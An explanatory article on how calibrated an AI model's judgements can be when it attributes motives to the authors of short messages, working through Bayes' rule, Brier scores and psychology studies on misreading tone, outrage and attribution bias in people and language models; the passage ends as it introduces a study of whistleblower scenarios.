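# Calibrated uncertainty when AI attributes motives to people from short texts

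## What does it mean to be calibrated about someone's motive?

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work out what other people meant by what they wrote. A motive attribution is a judgement about why a person wrote something, such as to hurt, deceive, manipulate, joke or inform. Often the model has only a sparse text, meaning a message or short exchange with little or no information about the author, the relationship or the occasion. The model will inevitably be wrong sometimes, but it can still be calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right.

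Take one message, which later sections come back to. It is a reply to some proposal about the weekend:

> Fine. Do what you want.

The same five words could come from a sender who is angry and wants the reader to feel it, or from one who is tired and wants the conversation to end. The sender may also be joking with someone they always talk to this way, typing in a hurry, or sincerely saying that the plan is fine.

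### Words, effect, emotion, motive

It is easy to run together four things here: the words, their effect on a reader, what the author felt, and the author's motive.

Of the four, the model has only the words, and they determine less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Someone can understand the sentence perfectly and still not know which it is. Philosophers call this the force of an utterance, as opposed to its content. Force depends on the words together with the speaker's seriousness and the circumstances. L. J. Cohen objected in 1964 that meaning already fixes force, since "I promise to read that novel" is a promise simply because of what it means, but a person who mumbles that sentence while asleep has promised nothing. A sparse text leaves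 out the circumstances a reader would need to identify the force.

Even knowing the force would not reveal the motive. A promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep is insincere, but it is still a promise. Permission presumably works the same way, so the sender can grant it while hoping the reader won't use it.

A text's effect varies from reader to reader. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants rated online comments for toxicity and disagreed in some way on 85% of them. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes the author's emotion, along with opinions, as a "private state", which a reader has to infer from cues that may be implicit or ambiguous.

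Motive is the hardest to define. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, treats it as a broader notion than intention. A man who kills someone for killing his brother acts from revenge, a motive based on a past event rather than a future goal. Guver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, ties motives more closely to goals, treating them as the desires whose satisfaction marks the completion of what the agent set out to do. For text messages, this difference rarely matters much, but Anscombe's distinction between motives and mental causes does. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers the question "Why?" with a mental cause rather than a motive. Tiredness and haste, in the list above, are more like being startled. They explain why the message came out curt, while the motive behind it may have been only to answer the question.

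The same five words can go with any of these combinations:

| The sender | Emotion | Motive | Effect on the reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| likes the plan | contentment | to give permission | pleased |
| is getting off a bus | none to speak of | to answer quickly | hurt |
| is furious but dreads a row | anger | to avoid a fight | notices nothing |
| wants the reader to feel guilty and stay home | calm | to manipulate | goes out cheerfully |

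So someone can write these words without anger or ill will, and without doing any harm. The reader can feel hurt when the sender isn't angry, and the sender can be angry without wanting to hurt anyone. A sender can also try to manipulate the reader without being angry or succeeding. All of these can also happen without these particular words, since an angry sender who wants to hurt someone can just not reply.

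### Where models make these judgements

In the most familiar setting, a user copies a text message into ChatGPT and asks what the other person meant. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how models answer such questions and finds that they mostly settle on one interpretation. The test uses situations where several interpretations are plausible, nobody can directly verify the person's intention at that moment, and the choice of interpretation affects the relationship or what to do next. The message "Fine. Do what you want." meets all three conditions.

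Moderation systems score posts in bulk. OpenAI offers one that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content, which the company describes as the model's confidence that the input contains such content. Nearly all the categories concern the text itself, but one is closer to a judgment about the person, because it covers speakers who express that they are harming themselves or intend to. OpenAI also warns customers that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on these scores may need recalibration.

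Perspective, a tool that publishers use to moderate comments, measures something else. According to Perspective API's *How it Works*, its scores reflect the "perceived impact" of a comment on a conversation. A user on GitHub quoted the tool's documentation on how to read them: a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. That is an admirably clear meaning for a number, but it is about readers. The score could be perfectly calibrated even if every author of such a comment had been joking. (Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, is closing it after December 31, 2026.)

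Assistants also judge the motives of the people who talk to them. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic describes a user who asks about the tactics of people who prey on children. The question could come from a malicious actor or a worried parent, and the model typically can't verify who is asking. In the same guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. An AI agent that handles someone's mail has a similar problem with an urgent request for bank details, which may come from a hurried colleague or a thief.

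### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated about motives if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose it gives 70% to the claim that the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." meant to hurt. The sender either did or didn't, so checking whether the model's 70% is calibrated takes many judgements, not just this one.

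Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, starts from a looser condition, under which the probabilities over a set of events only have to add up to the number of events that occur. Calibration of this sort gives the reader "how many" but not "which ones". A very inaccurate model can meet this condition over the whole set. If three of ten messages are hostile, a model could put 100% on three harmless ones and 0% on the rest. Its probabilities would add up to three, as required, but it would be wrong about six of the ten messages. Checking calibration at each probability level would reveal the problem. Calibration at every level also lets people with different stakes use the same forecast. In Höltgen's example, someone who minds getting soaked three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing should take one whenever the chance of rain is above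 25%, while someone with different preferences will have a different threshold.

Calibration does not pick out one correct probability for a message. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different one. In the same way, one model might treat the example as a curt reply and another as a reply between partners. They could arrive at 60% and 30%, and over thousands of messages both could be calibrated. (How far the words themselves should move the number is a question for Bayes' rule, which the next section takes up.)

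Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the motive is present than to those where it is absent. A model can be calibrated without it. If 100 of 1,000 messages are hostile, the base rate (how common the motive is among messages of this kind) is 10%. A model that answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the messages are hostile. But it can't distinguish hostile messages from the rest, since it gives "You make me sick" and "See you at six" the same number. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that this constant forecast is the only one that is fully calibrated with no discrimination. A calibrated model that ever departs from the base rate must therefore have some ability to tell hostile messages from others.

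A model that gives every hostile message a 90% probability of being hostile, and every harmless one 80%, separates the two groups without a mistake. But its probabilities add up to 810 hostile messages, when there are 100.

Researchers disagree about how much calibration matters. Höltgen quotes Perdomo and Recht, who hold that its value lies in communication and that beyond a shared interpretation of the numbers "calibration doesn't mean much". Höltgen answers that when two predictors discriminate equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. The 90/80 model supports this, since anyone who believed its numbers would treat nearly everybody as hostile. But discrimination is harder to achieve than calibration. Relabelling 90% as 100% and 80% as 0% would make the 90/80 model perfect, while no relabelling would do the same for the model that always answers 10%.

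### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines both properties in one number. For each case, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the motive was present, 0 if not) and square the result. The score is the average over all n cases, and lower is better:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here are five invented judgements on whether the sender meant to hurt.

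| Message | Stated probability | Meant to hurt? | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fine. Do what you want." | 0.7 | no (0) | 0.49 |
| "Nobody wanted you there anyway." | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| "Can't talk now." | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |
| "Good for you." | 0.4 | yes (1) | 0.36 |
| "Running late, start without me." | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.91, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.182. More than half of the total comes from the first message. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and answering with the base rate of these five messages, 0.4, would have scored 0.24, so the model did somewhat better than either constant answer. Rounding each probability to a flat yes or no would have put the model on the right side just as often, three times out of five, but its score would have worsened to 0.40 because rounding discards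 its uncertainty.

Overstating one's confidence worsens the expected Brier score, where lower is better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the expected score for a single case as p² − 2pq + q, where p is the stated probability and q is the true one. This is lowest when p equals q. Suppose 60% of messages that look just like this one are hostile. Stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. The gap is the square of the error, 0.3². A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score.

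By the same formula, even a perfect forecaster, who sets p = q, has an expected score of q − q², which rises to 0.25 when q = 0.5. If half the people who send "Fine. Do what you want." are angry, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other half, then no one judging anger from that text alone can expect to score below 0.25.

Brier scores from different collections of messages are hard to compare, and a low score does not prove good calibration, because the score also depends on how easy the outcomes are to predict. In simulations of medical predictions, Hoessly gave one model the exact true risks, and its median score was 0.168. A model with a bias of 0.1 added to its predictions got a better (lower) score of 0.064 on another set of simulated patients, whose outcomes were easier to predict.

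*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the usual way to split a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always gives the base rate. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains that finding the other two starts with replacing each stated probability with a calibrated one, such as the share of cases given that probability in which the motive was present. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the corrected probabilities score than the base rate.

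For the 1,000 messages above, uncertainty is 0.09. The model that always answers 10% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so it scores 0.09. The 90/80 model has the maximum discrimination, 0.09, but its miscalibration is 0.577, so it scores 0.577. The 90/80 model sorts all the messages correctly, yet its Brier score is worse than that of a model that can't tell any two apart, and reporting only the total score hides this.

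Five cases are enough to illustrate the sum but far too few to test calibration. Höltgen calculates that if a model's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average, at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 judgements would make that error look smaller than 0.05. Checking each probability level separately requires even more cases.

### Where the true answer comes from

Measuring calibration requires knowing whether each judgment was right, which is hard to determine for motives. Researchers have four main ways to determine this.

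- They can ask the author, which gives a first-party label: Li and colleagues had 123 social media users mark the emotions (not the motives) in 729 of their own posts.
- They can instruct people to write something deceptive, and then they know which texts are lies because they ordered them.
- They can use a game with hidden roles, where the end of the game reveals who had reason to deceive the others.
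- They can put the text to a vote of readers, which gives a third-party label.

Readers' interpretations and the sender's own account can disagree about the same message. Suppose seven in ten readers take "Fine. Do what you want." as hostile, but the sender reports having meant it kindly. A model that gives a 70% probability of hostility predicts the readers' judgments well but leans the wrong way about the sender. A later section discusses how to choose between the two.

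## How much does a short message reveal about its author's motive?

Before opening a reply to their weekend plan, a person can estimate the probability that the sender means to hurt them from how often such replies are meant that way. If the reply reads "Fine. Do what you want.", they should then change their estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

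odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds before reading come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the words are if the author had the motive than if not:

likelihood ratio = P(words | motive) / P(words | no motive)

Suppose 10,000 people answer a proposal about the weekend, and 500 of them (5%) want to hurt the person who made it. If 4% of those 500 and 1% of the other 9,500 write exactly these five words, that makes 20 hostile messages and 95 others. The words are evidence of hostility, because hostile people are four times as likely to write them (a likelihood ratio of 4). But only 20 of the 115 people who wrote them, about 17%, wanted to hurt the proposer.

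These words fit a hostile motive very well, but the likelihood ratio depends just as much on how often everyone else writes them, and tired, hurried, joking and contented people all do. Short texts usually have small likelihood ratios because people with different motives write the same words. A longer message gives its author more chances to write something that only an angry person would write. Some short messages still have large ratios, such as "Nobody wanted you there anyway", which is hard to send kindly.

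Senders can also make the ratio smaller on purpose. A manipulator who wants to pass for a considerate friend will choose the words that a considerate friend would use, and the better the imitation, the closer the ratio gets to 1. At exactly 1, reading the message changes nothing. (How well people and models detect lies is the subject of a later section.)

### Sarcasm by e-mail

The 4% and 1% above are invented. How often readers correctly identify a sender's tone gives a rough idea of realistic ratios. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on how well people convey tone and emotion in writing, and how well they think they do. None measured hostile or deceitful motives, but judging whether someone is being sarcastic at least involves judging what they meant.

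In one experiment with 30 pairs of students, senders communicated a list of statements, half sarcastic and half serious, some by e-mail and others by voice recording. According to Vickers, a business researcher who summarised the work for managers, listeners correctly told sarcasm from seriousness 73% of the time and e-mail readers 56%, which the researchers considered no better than chance. The e-mail senders had expected their readers to be right about 78% of the time. The readers were even more overconfident and thought they had interpreted about 90% of the messages correctly.

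Other experiments in the series found similar problems when people tried to convey sadness and anger by e-mail. But Kruger and colleagues caution that e-mail readers were 84% accurate in one of the studies, so it would be wrong to conclude that text never conveys tone.

Kruger and colleagues propose that senders are overconfident because of egocentrism, the difficulty of getting away from one's own perspective. A sender who intends a sentence sarcastically "hears" the sarcasm while typing it, and forgets that the reader will not. To test this, the researchers changed what senders heard, for example by having them read a sarcastic message aloud in a serious voice. According to Vickers, this nearly eliminated their overconfidence. In another experiment, students e-mailed five jokes to someone else and greatly overestimated how funny the recipient would find them, but they may simply have had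 a high opinion of their jokes. The reading-aloud experiment is better evidence for egocentrism, because a different tone of voice gives the sender another perspective on the same words.

Egocentrism would also help explain why short texts give so few clues to their author's motive. Someone who thinks "Fine. Do what you want." is obviously friendly has no reason to add anything.

### From accuracy to probability

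An accuracy figure can be turned into a likelihood ratio if we assume that readers misjudge hostile and harmless messages at the same rate. A reader with 84% accuracy would then call 84% of hostile messages hostile, along with 16% of harmless ones, so the verdict "hostile" has a likelihood ratio of 84/16, or 5.25. If 50 of 1,000 messages are hostile, this reader will flag 42 of them and 152 of the 950 harmless ones. About 22% of the 194 flagged messages are therefore hostile.

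The same calculation works for the other figures:

| Reader's accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Likelihood ratio | A 5% base rate becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56% | e-mail, sarcasm experiment | 1.27 | 6% |
| 73% | voice, sarcasm experiment | 2.70 | 12% |
| 84% | e-mail, a more successful study | 5.25 | 22% |
| 90% | what e-mail readers believed about themselves | 9 | 32% |

If the base rate of hostile motives is 5%, a reading that is right 84% of the time still leaves a hostile motive unlikely, and one that is right 56% of the time barely changes the probability. If 56% really was chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. To get from 5% to even odds, a reader needs a likelihood ratio of 19, which means being right 95% of the time.

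The assumption of equal error rates matters a lot. Suppose a cautious reader catches 70% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On an even mix of messages, this reader is also right 84% of the time, but is 35 times as likely to flag a hostile message as a harmless one. A "hostile" verdict from this reader therefore raises the probability of hostility from 5% to about 65%. A suspicious reader who catches 98% and wrongly flags 30% has the same accuracy, but that reader's "hostile" verdict raises the probability from 5% to only about 15%. Judging how much weight to give a model's verdict therefore requires knowing both error rates.

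These figures also measure tone in a laboratory, where senders were trying to convey it. They illustrate the arithmetic and how strong a reading has to be, but they don't estimate how often a curt text is hostile.

### Emotions and everyday messages

Readers are more accurate when the question is broad. Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, asked students to convey 22 emotions by text without naming them. When recipients chose from a list, they picked the right emotion 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. When they had to supply the word themselves, they were right 20% of the time, not counting close synonyms. Of the wrong choices from the list, 91% were still of the right kind, positive or negative, so recipients mistook a good feeling for a bad one, or the reverse, in fewer than 5% of cases.

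If those errors were equally common in both directions, a reading of "negative" had a likelihood ratio of about 21, far larger than anything in the table above. But recipients also read a short description of the situation before each message, so their judgments were not based on the words alone. Knowing that someone feels bad also reveals little about motive, since a furious sender may dread a row or want one.

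An earlier study by the same author, *Understanding Miscommunication* (2021), comes closer to motive. Senders wrote text messages to perform one of 32 speech acts, such as agreeing, and recipients had to say which act it was. They recognised an act less often the more it threatened the other person's "face", roughly their dignity or standing. One explanation is that senders soften such messages: Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *"I get u". People correctly interpret the tone of text messages*, report that the recipients in Holtgraves's study found the messages more positive than the senders had intended. This is bad news for motive attribution, because people care most about detecting the unfriendly acts. Neither the senders' confidence nor the recipients' was related to whether the message got through. (In the emotion study, the senders' confidence was again unrelated to success, but the recipients'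 was not.)

Pollmann and Roos also ran the study that best matches the running example. They asked people to find a real reply from a friend to a proposal to do something together, and to rate how positive it had seemed on a scale from 1 to 9. They then asked the friends how positive they had meant the reply to be. In 171 pairs, the friends' average was 7.39 and the recipients' was 7.25. In a second study, of 61 work and school e-mails, the senders' average was 6.92 and the recipients' was 7.07. In both studies, the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than half a point in either direction.

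The researchers conclude that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly. On average, recipients did not read messages as more negative than intended. But for individual messages, the correlation between the sender's and recipient's ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for e-mails. A correlation of 0.33 means that one person's rating accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other's. Part of the reason may be that nearly all the messages were friendly, which leaves little variation to detect. People may also have avoided sending a researcher's survey to a friend who had been nasty to them. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary replies between people who get along, but provides little evidence about how well anyone spots the rare hostile one.

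### Outrage on Twitter

Political arguments between strangers are a harder test. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral outrage people felt when they tweeted with the outrage readers thought they felt. Moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, is an emotion, not a motive.

In 2020 the researchers collected tweets about contentious events in American politics, such as the Senate hearings for the Supreme Court nominee Amy Coney Barrett. They used a classifier to pick out tweets that almost certainly did or almost certainly didn't express outrage. Within 15 minutes of a tweet, they messaged its author and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it, on scales from 1 to 7. 333 authors answered, and the median author replied after 106 minutes in the first study and 25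 minutes in the second. Then 650 observers, all Democrats or Republicans, rated the authors' feelings from the tweets, without seeing names or profile pictures.

Observers saw more outrage in tweets than the authors reported feeling, by 0.59 points in the first study, 0.58 in the second, and 0.62 in a third that showed the second study's tweets to new observers. For happiness, the differences were small (−0.13, −0.17 and −0.06) and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so observers did not exaggerate every feeling. Their outrage ratings did correlate with the authors' own, so the tweets contained some information about how outraged the authors were.

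Observers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation between observers. Brady and colleagues suggest that heavy users have seen a lot of outrage and have come to expect it, which in Bayesian terms would give them a higher base rate. The correlations are consistent with that explanation, but they can't show that using social media caused the difference.

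The gap was practically the same in both studies, even though the authors took four times as long to reply in the first, which suggests that it didn't arise because they had calmed down before answering. It is harder to rule out that they exaggerated their outrage when they wrote the messages. People can get attention and approval by sounding outraged online, and Brady and colleagues could not fully separate authors who overstate their outrage from observers who over-read it. In both cases, the observer overestimates the author's outrage. The authors were also an unusual group, since the researchers could only message people who accepted messages from strangers, and only 6% and 16% of those they contacted in the two studies replied.

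Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data and found that a processing error had duplicated observations in all three studies. The effects remained after Carriere corrected the error, so the findings are unlikely to come from a mistake in the analysis. The reanalysis uses the same authors and observers, so it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

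In a follow-up experiment, Brady and colleagues built two Twitter feeds from tweets they had collected. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported hardly any outrage, between 1.2 and 1.4 on average. But earlier observers had overestimated the outrage in the first feed by about four points and in the second by about one and a half. People who saw the first feed rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.82, while those who saw the second rated it at 3.53. Misreading messages can therefore lead readers to overestimate how common outrage is, and if they apply that estimate to the next message, they are more likely to misread it too.

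### What context changes

The less the words reveal, the more a reader's expectations matter. *When what you type isn't what they read* (Epley and Kruger, 2005) describes an experiment in which students interviewed someone after a fake photograph and biography led them to expect that person to be either clever or not. Half did the interview by telephone and half by typing. The researchers transcribed the telephone answers and sent them to the students who were typing, so both groups received the same words. Expectations affected the final impression of the person's intelligence in the typed interviews but not in the telephone ones. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio close to 1 leaves the prior belief almost unchanged. The experiment had only 19 interviewers in each group and measured judgements of ability, so it is modest evidence about motives.

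Expectations are useful when they come from true information about the situation. Context, such as earlier messages, the relationship or the occasion, can change both the prior probability of a motive and the likelihood ratio. If the two people argued an hour ago, a hostile reply is more likely before anyone reads it. The likelihood ratio changes because it now compares how often this sender, in this situation, would write these words with and without the motive.

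Suppose a friend answers "Fine. Do what you want." 30% of the time when trying to hurt and 25% of the time otherwise. The ratio of those rates is 1.2, so the message raises the probability that the friend is trying to hurt from a base rate of 5% to 6%. Another friend, who normally answers with exclamation marks and hearts, sends this message 20% of the time when trying to hurt but only 1% of the time otherwise. The ratio is then 20, and the same five words raise the probability from 5% to 51%. A model given only the message has to average over both kinds of friend. Evidence that the second friend was getting off a bus would lower the ratio again, because people getting off a bus send curt messages whatever they feel.

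Context can also make a harmless-looking message worse. Pollmann and Roos describe a study by Sillars and Zorn (2021), who asked people for work e-mails that they had found negative. The recipients rated the e-mails' negativity at 5.09 on a seven-point scale, while outsiders rated it at 4.5. One e-mail required all staff to work at least two Sundays a month. An outsider might find that merely annoying, but the recipient was a churchgoer. The study shows that outsiders, including any model given such an e-mail, lack information that the recipient uses. It doesn't show who was right about the senders' motives, because Sillars and Zorn never asked the senders what they had meant.

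### Several cues in one message

A reader might try to get a larger ratio by combining cues. The message "Fine. Do what you want." is short, has a full stop after "Fine", and has no emoji. If each cue is twice as common in hostile messages as in others, multiplying gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would raise a 5% base rate to about 30%.

Multiplying is valid only if the cues are independent among hostile messages and also among harmless ones, and cues from the same message rarely are. Suppose 60% of hostile senders and 30% of other senders write tersely on a given day, and that terse writers produce all three cues while nobody else produces any. Each cue then has a ratio of 2, but the three together also have a ratio of only 2, because the second and third add no information to the first, so the right answer is about 10%.

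The correct rule for two cues is to multiply the ratio for the first by the ratio for the second *given the first*:

ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A)

Real cues overlap less than in this example, so the true ratio would usually lie between 2 and 8. Sometimes two cues together are stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios suggests. "Good for you" and a row of clapping hands are each usually friendly, but together they can be an insult. A second reader's opinion, like a second cue, can overlap with the first. If two people judge the same five words and both think of anger first, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent observations would be.

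### Is charity a claim about base rates?

Applying the principle of charity to messages like these means preferring an interpretation on which the author is reasonable and means well. The principle is more technical in the philosophy of language, where Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a speaker's words at all unless we take most of the speaker's beliefs to be true. For short messages, the principle seems to be a rule for judging motives correctly, but it could also be about treating people well.

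If charity means assuming that most people mean well, it is a claim about base rates that is true in some settings and false in others. The friends in Pollmann and Roos's study meant their replies to be very positive on average, so a charitable guess was usually a good one, but it would usually be a bad one for suspected phishing e-mails. Bayes' rule already takes the base rate into account. The 22% in the earlier example is that low because 95% of the senders meant no harm. A reader who lowers it to 10% out of charity counts the senders' good intentions twice and will be miscalibrated, since 22 of every 100 such messages will still be hostile.

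A known bias in the reader is a better reason to lower the number. The observers in Brady and colleagues' studies overestimated outrage by about 0.6 points, so subtracting 0.6 would have made them more accurate on average. But that correction is for one emotion in one setting. Recipients of everyday texts and e-mails showed no such bias, so the same correction would introduce an error.

Treating a message charitably doesn't require assigning any particular probability to a kind motive. Someone who thinks there is a 22% chance that a friend meant to hurt, or even a 60% chance, can still answer as if the message were kind, because a false accusation may do more damage than letting a slight pass. Where missing a threat would do more harm than a false alarm, the same reasoning supports acting with suspicion. Brady and colleagues mention this imbalance as one reason why people see too much negativity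 in text. In both cases, it is a mistake to let the harm an error would do change the estimate, because that harm doesn't affect how likely the error is.

So charity can be both a claim about base rates, which needs data on the kind of message in question, and a rule of conduct, which needs an argument about consequences. The rule also helps because a charitable reader is more likely to ask what the sender meant. Pollmann and Roos quote an exchange in which someone received the reply "K." and asked whether the sender was mad. The sender said no and was apparently puzzled by the question, though some people who are mad also say no.

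## Do models blame character when circumstances explain a message?

A reader should see less anger in "Fine. Do what you want." after learning that the sender typed it while getting off a bus. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s that people give such circumstances too little weight and still read attitudes and character into the words. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may do the same.

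### The Castro essays

Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought. They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned it. Students rated the writer's attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for). When they believed the writer had chosen the side, their ratings averaged about 60 for the pro-Castro essay and about 17 for the anti-Castro one. When they believed the side was assigned, the averages were about 44 and 23. Students still inferred a 21-point difference in attitude, even though an assigned essay should be a poor guide to its writer's opinions.

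In *The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings* (1977), Lee Ross gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to people's tendency to explain behavior by a person's dispositions, such as traits and attitudes, and to underrate the situation.

The experiment resembles reading motives from text, because the reader has to infer something private from a stranger's words and one fact about the circumstances. But readers judged an attitude rather than a motive, and Jones and Harris wrote the essays themselves, so there was no real opinion to check the estimates against.

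The students also knew about the assignment. A model makes the fundamental attribution error if it is told about the bus and its estimate of the sender's anger barely falls. A model given only "Fine. Do what you want." can't make that error, because nobody mentioned the bus. It can still misjudge how often curt messages have innocent causes, but that is a mistake about base rates and likelihood ratios.

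### Is it really an error?

Inferring a writer's views from an assigned essay can be rational. Suppose 20% of students support Castro. If supporters and opponents write the assigned essay equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the essay reveals nothing about the writer's views. But if 90% of supporters can write a convincing defence of Castro on demand and only 45% of opponents can, the ratio is 2, and a convincing essay raises the probability of support from 20% to 33%. A text reveals more about its writer's views when the situation puts less pressure on what they write.

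Jones and Harris's students did take the assignment into account, since it halved the gap between their ratings of the two essays, from about 42 points to 21. Whether they should have adjusted more depends on how well people argue for things they don't believe, which the students had little way of knowing.

Another objection is to the popular version of the theory, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Bertram Malle (2006) pooled 173 studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* and found almost no such difference overall, with average effects from −0.016 to 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. It also appeared when people explained hypothetical events, which is a problem for tests of models because they mostly use invented stories.

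Malle's result doesn't refute the essay experiment, which never compared how people explain their own behavior with how they explain other people's. The experiment still supports the fairly narrow finding that readers who know a writer was under pressure often treat the words as evidence of what the writer thinks. The size of this mistake depends on how strong the pressure was. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people attribute other people's behavior to character and their own to circumstances.

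### Choosing an explanation from a list

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure the fundamental attribution error in models, and it tests the part of the theory that Malle found weakest. It covered 20 models, now old, and 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. For the fundamental attribution error, each case described a controversial action by a manager. The model took the role of either the manager or an observer and chose between a dispositional and a situational explanation on a seven-point scale. The bias score was highest if the model attributed the action to the situation as the manager and to disposition as the observer.

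OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a modest asymmetry, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned beforehand. The asymmetry score can't detect whether a model blames character too often overall, which matters most for reading messages. A model that always blamed character, in itself and in everyone else, would score 0.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, measured how far models lean towards internal causes in general. Their prompts described a success or a failure, such as "Amina failed her programming class", and offered four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. From the probabilities that a model gave to each option, they calculated

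d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

A model that gives effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 has a d of 0.4, so it leans towards the person.

The researchers compared three sizes of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller models relied more on luck and difficulty to explain outcomes, particularly failures, while the largest relied more on effort and ability. The largest model was also more likely to credit circumstances for a success than to blame them for a failure, which is a harsh way to judge people.

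This is weak evidence that more capable models blame people more. The study tested only three models from one family, and other parts of it complicate the result. When the scenario contained two people, the 70-billion-parameter model moved further towards internal causes in the main analysis, but a breakdown in the appendix showed it relying on difficulty and luck.

The prompts also include no information about why Amina failed. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that no answer is correct. They mainly wanted to find out whether models explain the same outcome differently for people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities, and they can test that without a correct answer by checking whether the explanation changes with the name. But "low effort" is not an attribution error if nothing in the story suggests that the exam was hard.

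Choosing from a list is also easier than interpreting a stranger's message. The list gives the model an innocent explanation to consider, while a real message such as "Fine. Do what you want." comes with no list. The list may also leave out the right answer, for example that the sender was joking. And when a model picks "was in a hurry", its choice doesn't show how much probability it still assigns to the sender having meant to hurt.

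A closer equivalent of the Castro experiment would be to ask a model for that probability twice, with and without the bus, and compare both answers with what senders in each situation say they meant. No study in this section does that.

### What is the tweet for?

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* uses real messages from strangers. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) had three small open models (Llama3, Mistral and Gemma) classify tweets about two Californian wildfires as requests for help or offers of it. One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from the fire and gave a link. Llama3, told to think step by step, classified it as a request for help. When the researchers had the model write down the user's goal first, it wrote that the user wanted to connect horse owners with shelter and classified the tweet as "offering help".

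This extra step raised Llama3's score from 80.8 to 88.7 on tweets about one fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 on tweets about the other. (The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives both classes equal weight, however many tweets each contains.) Mistral's score rose from 77.6 to 81.8 and from 79.4 to 87.4, respectively. In a separate task, the models sorted tweets about floods by theme. Having them first summarize each tweet to bring out its context generally helped too, but by less.

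Salemi and colleagues describe a bias opposite to the one Ross named. When they asked the models which kind of cause matters more for detecting intent, all three underrated dispositional causes, which in their study include the user's goals. But a goal is not a character trait. Someone can share a link to help strangers without being a generous person, or want to hurt a friend for ten minutes after an argument. A model that underrates people's goals could therefore still attribute too much to their character.

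It is also doubtful that an attribution bias explains the improvement. The models got no new information, since they wrote the goals themselves. Asking what the user wants to achieve is nearly the same as asking whether the user wants to give help or get it, so the extra step may just have made the models attend to the question. The technique is useful either way, and Llama3 still beat its original scores when it used goals written by another model. But for a message like "Fine. Do what you want." it could backfire, because a model that has to write down one goal before answering may treat its guess as a fact.

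### Whistleblowers and soldiers

Wu and Dreher (2026) asked about motives directly in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In their story, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the physician's moral character and four kinds of motive on six-point scales. The researchers compared these ratings with those from two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742.

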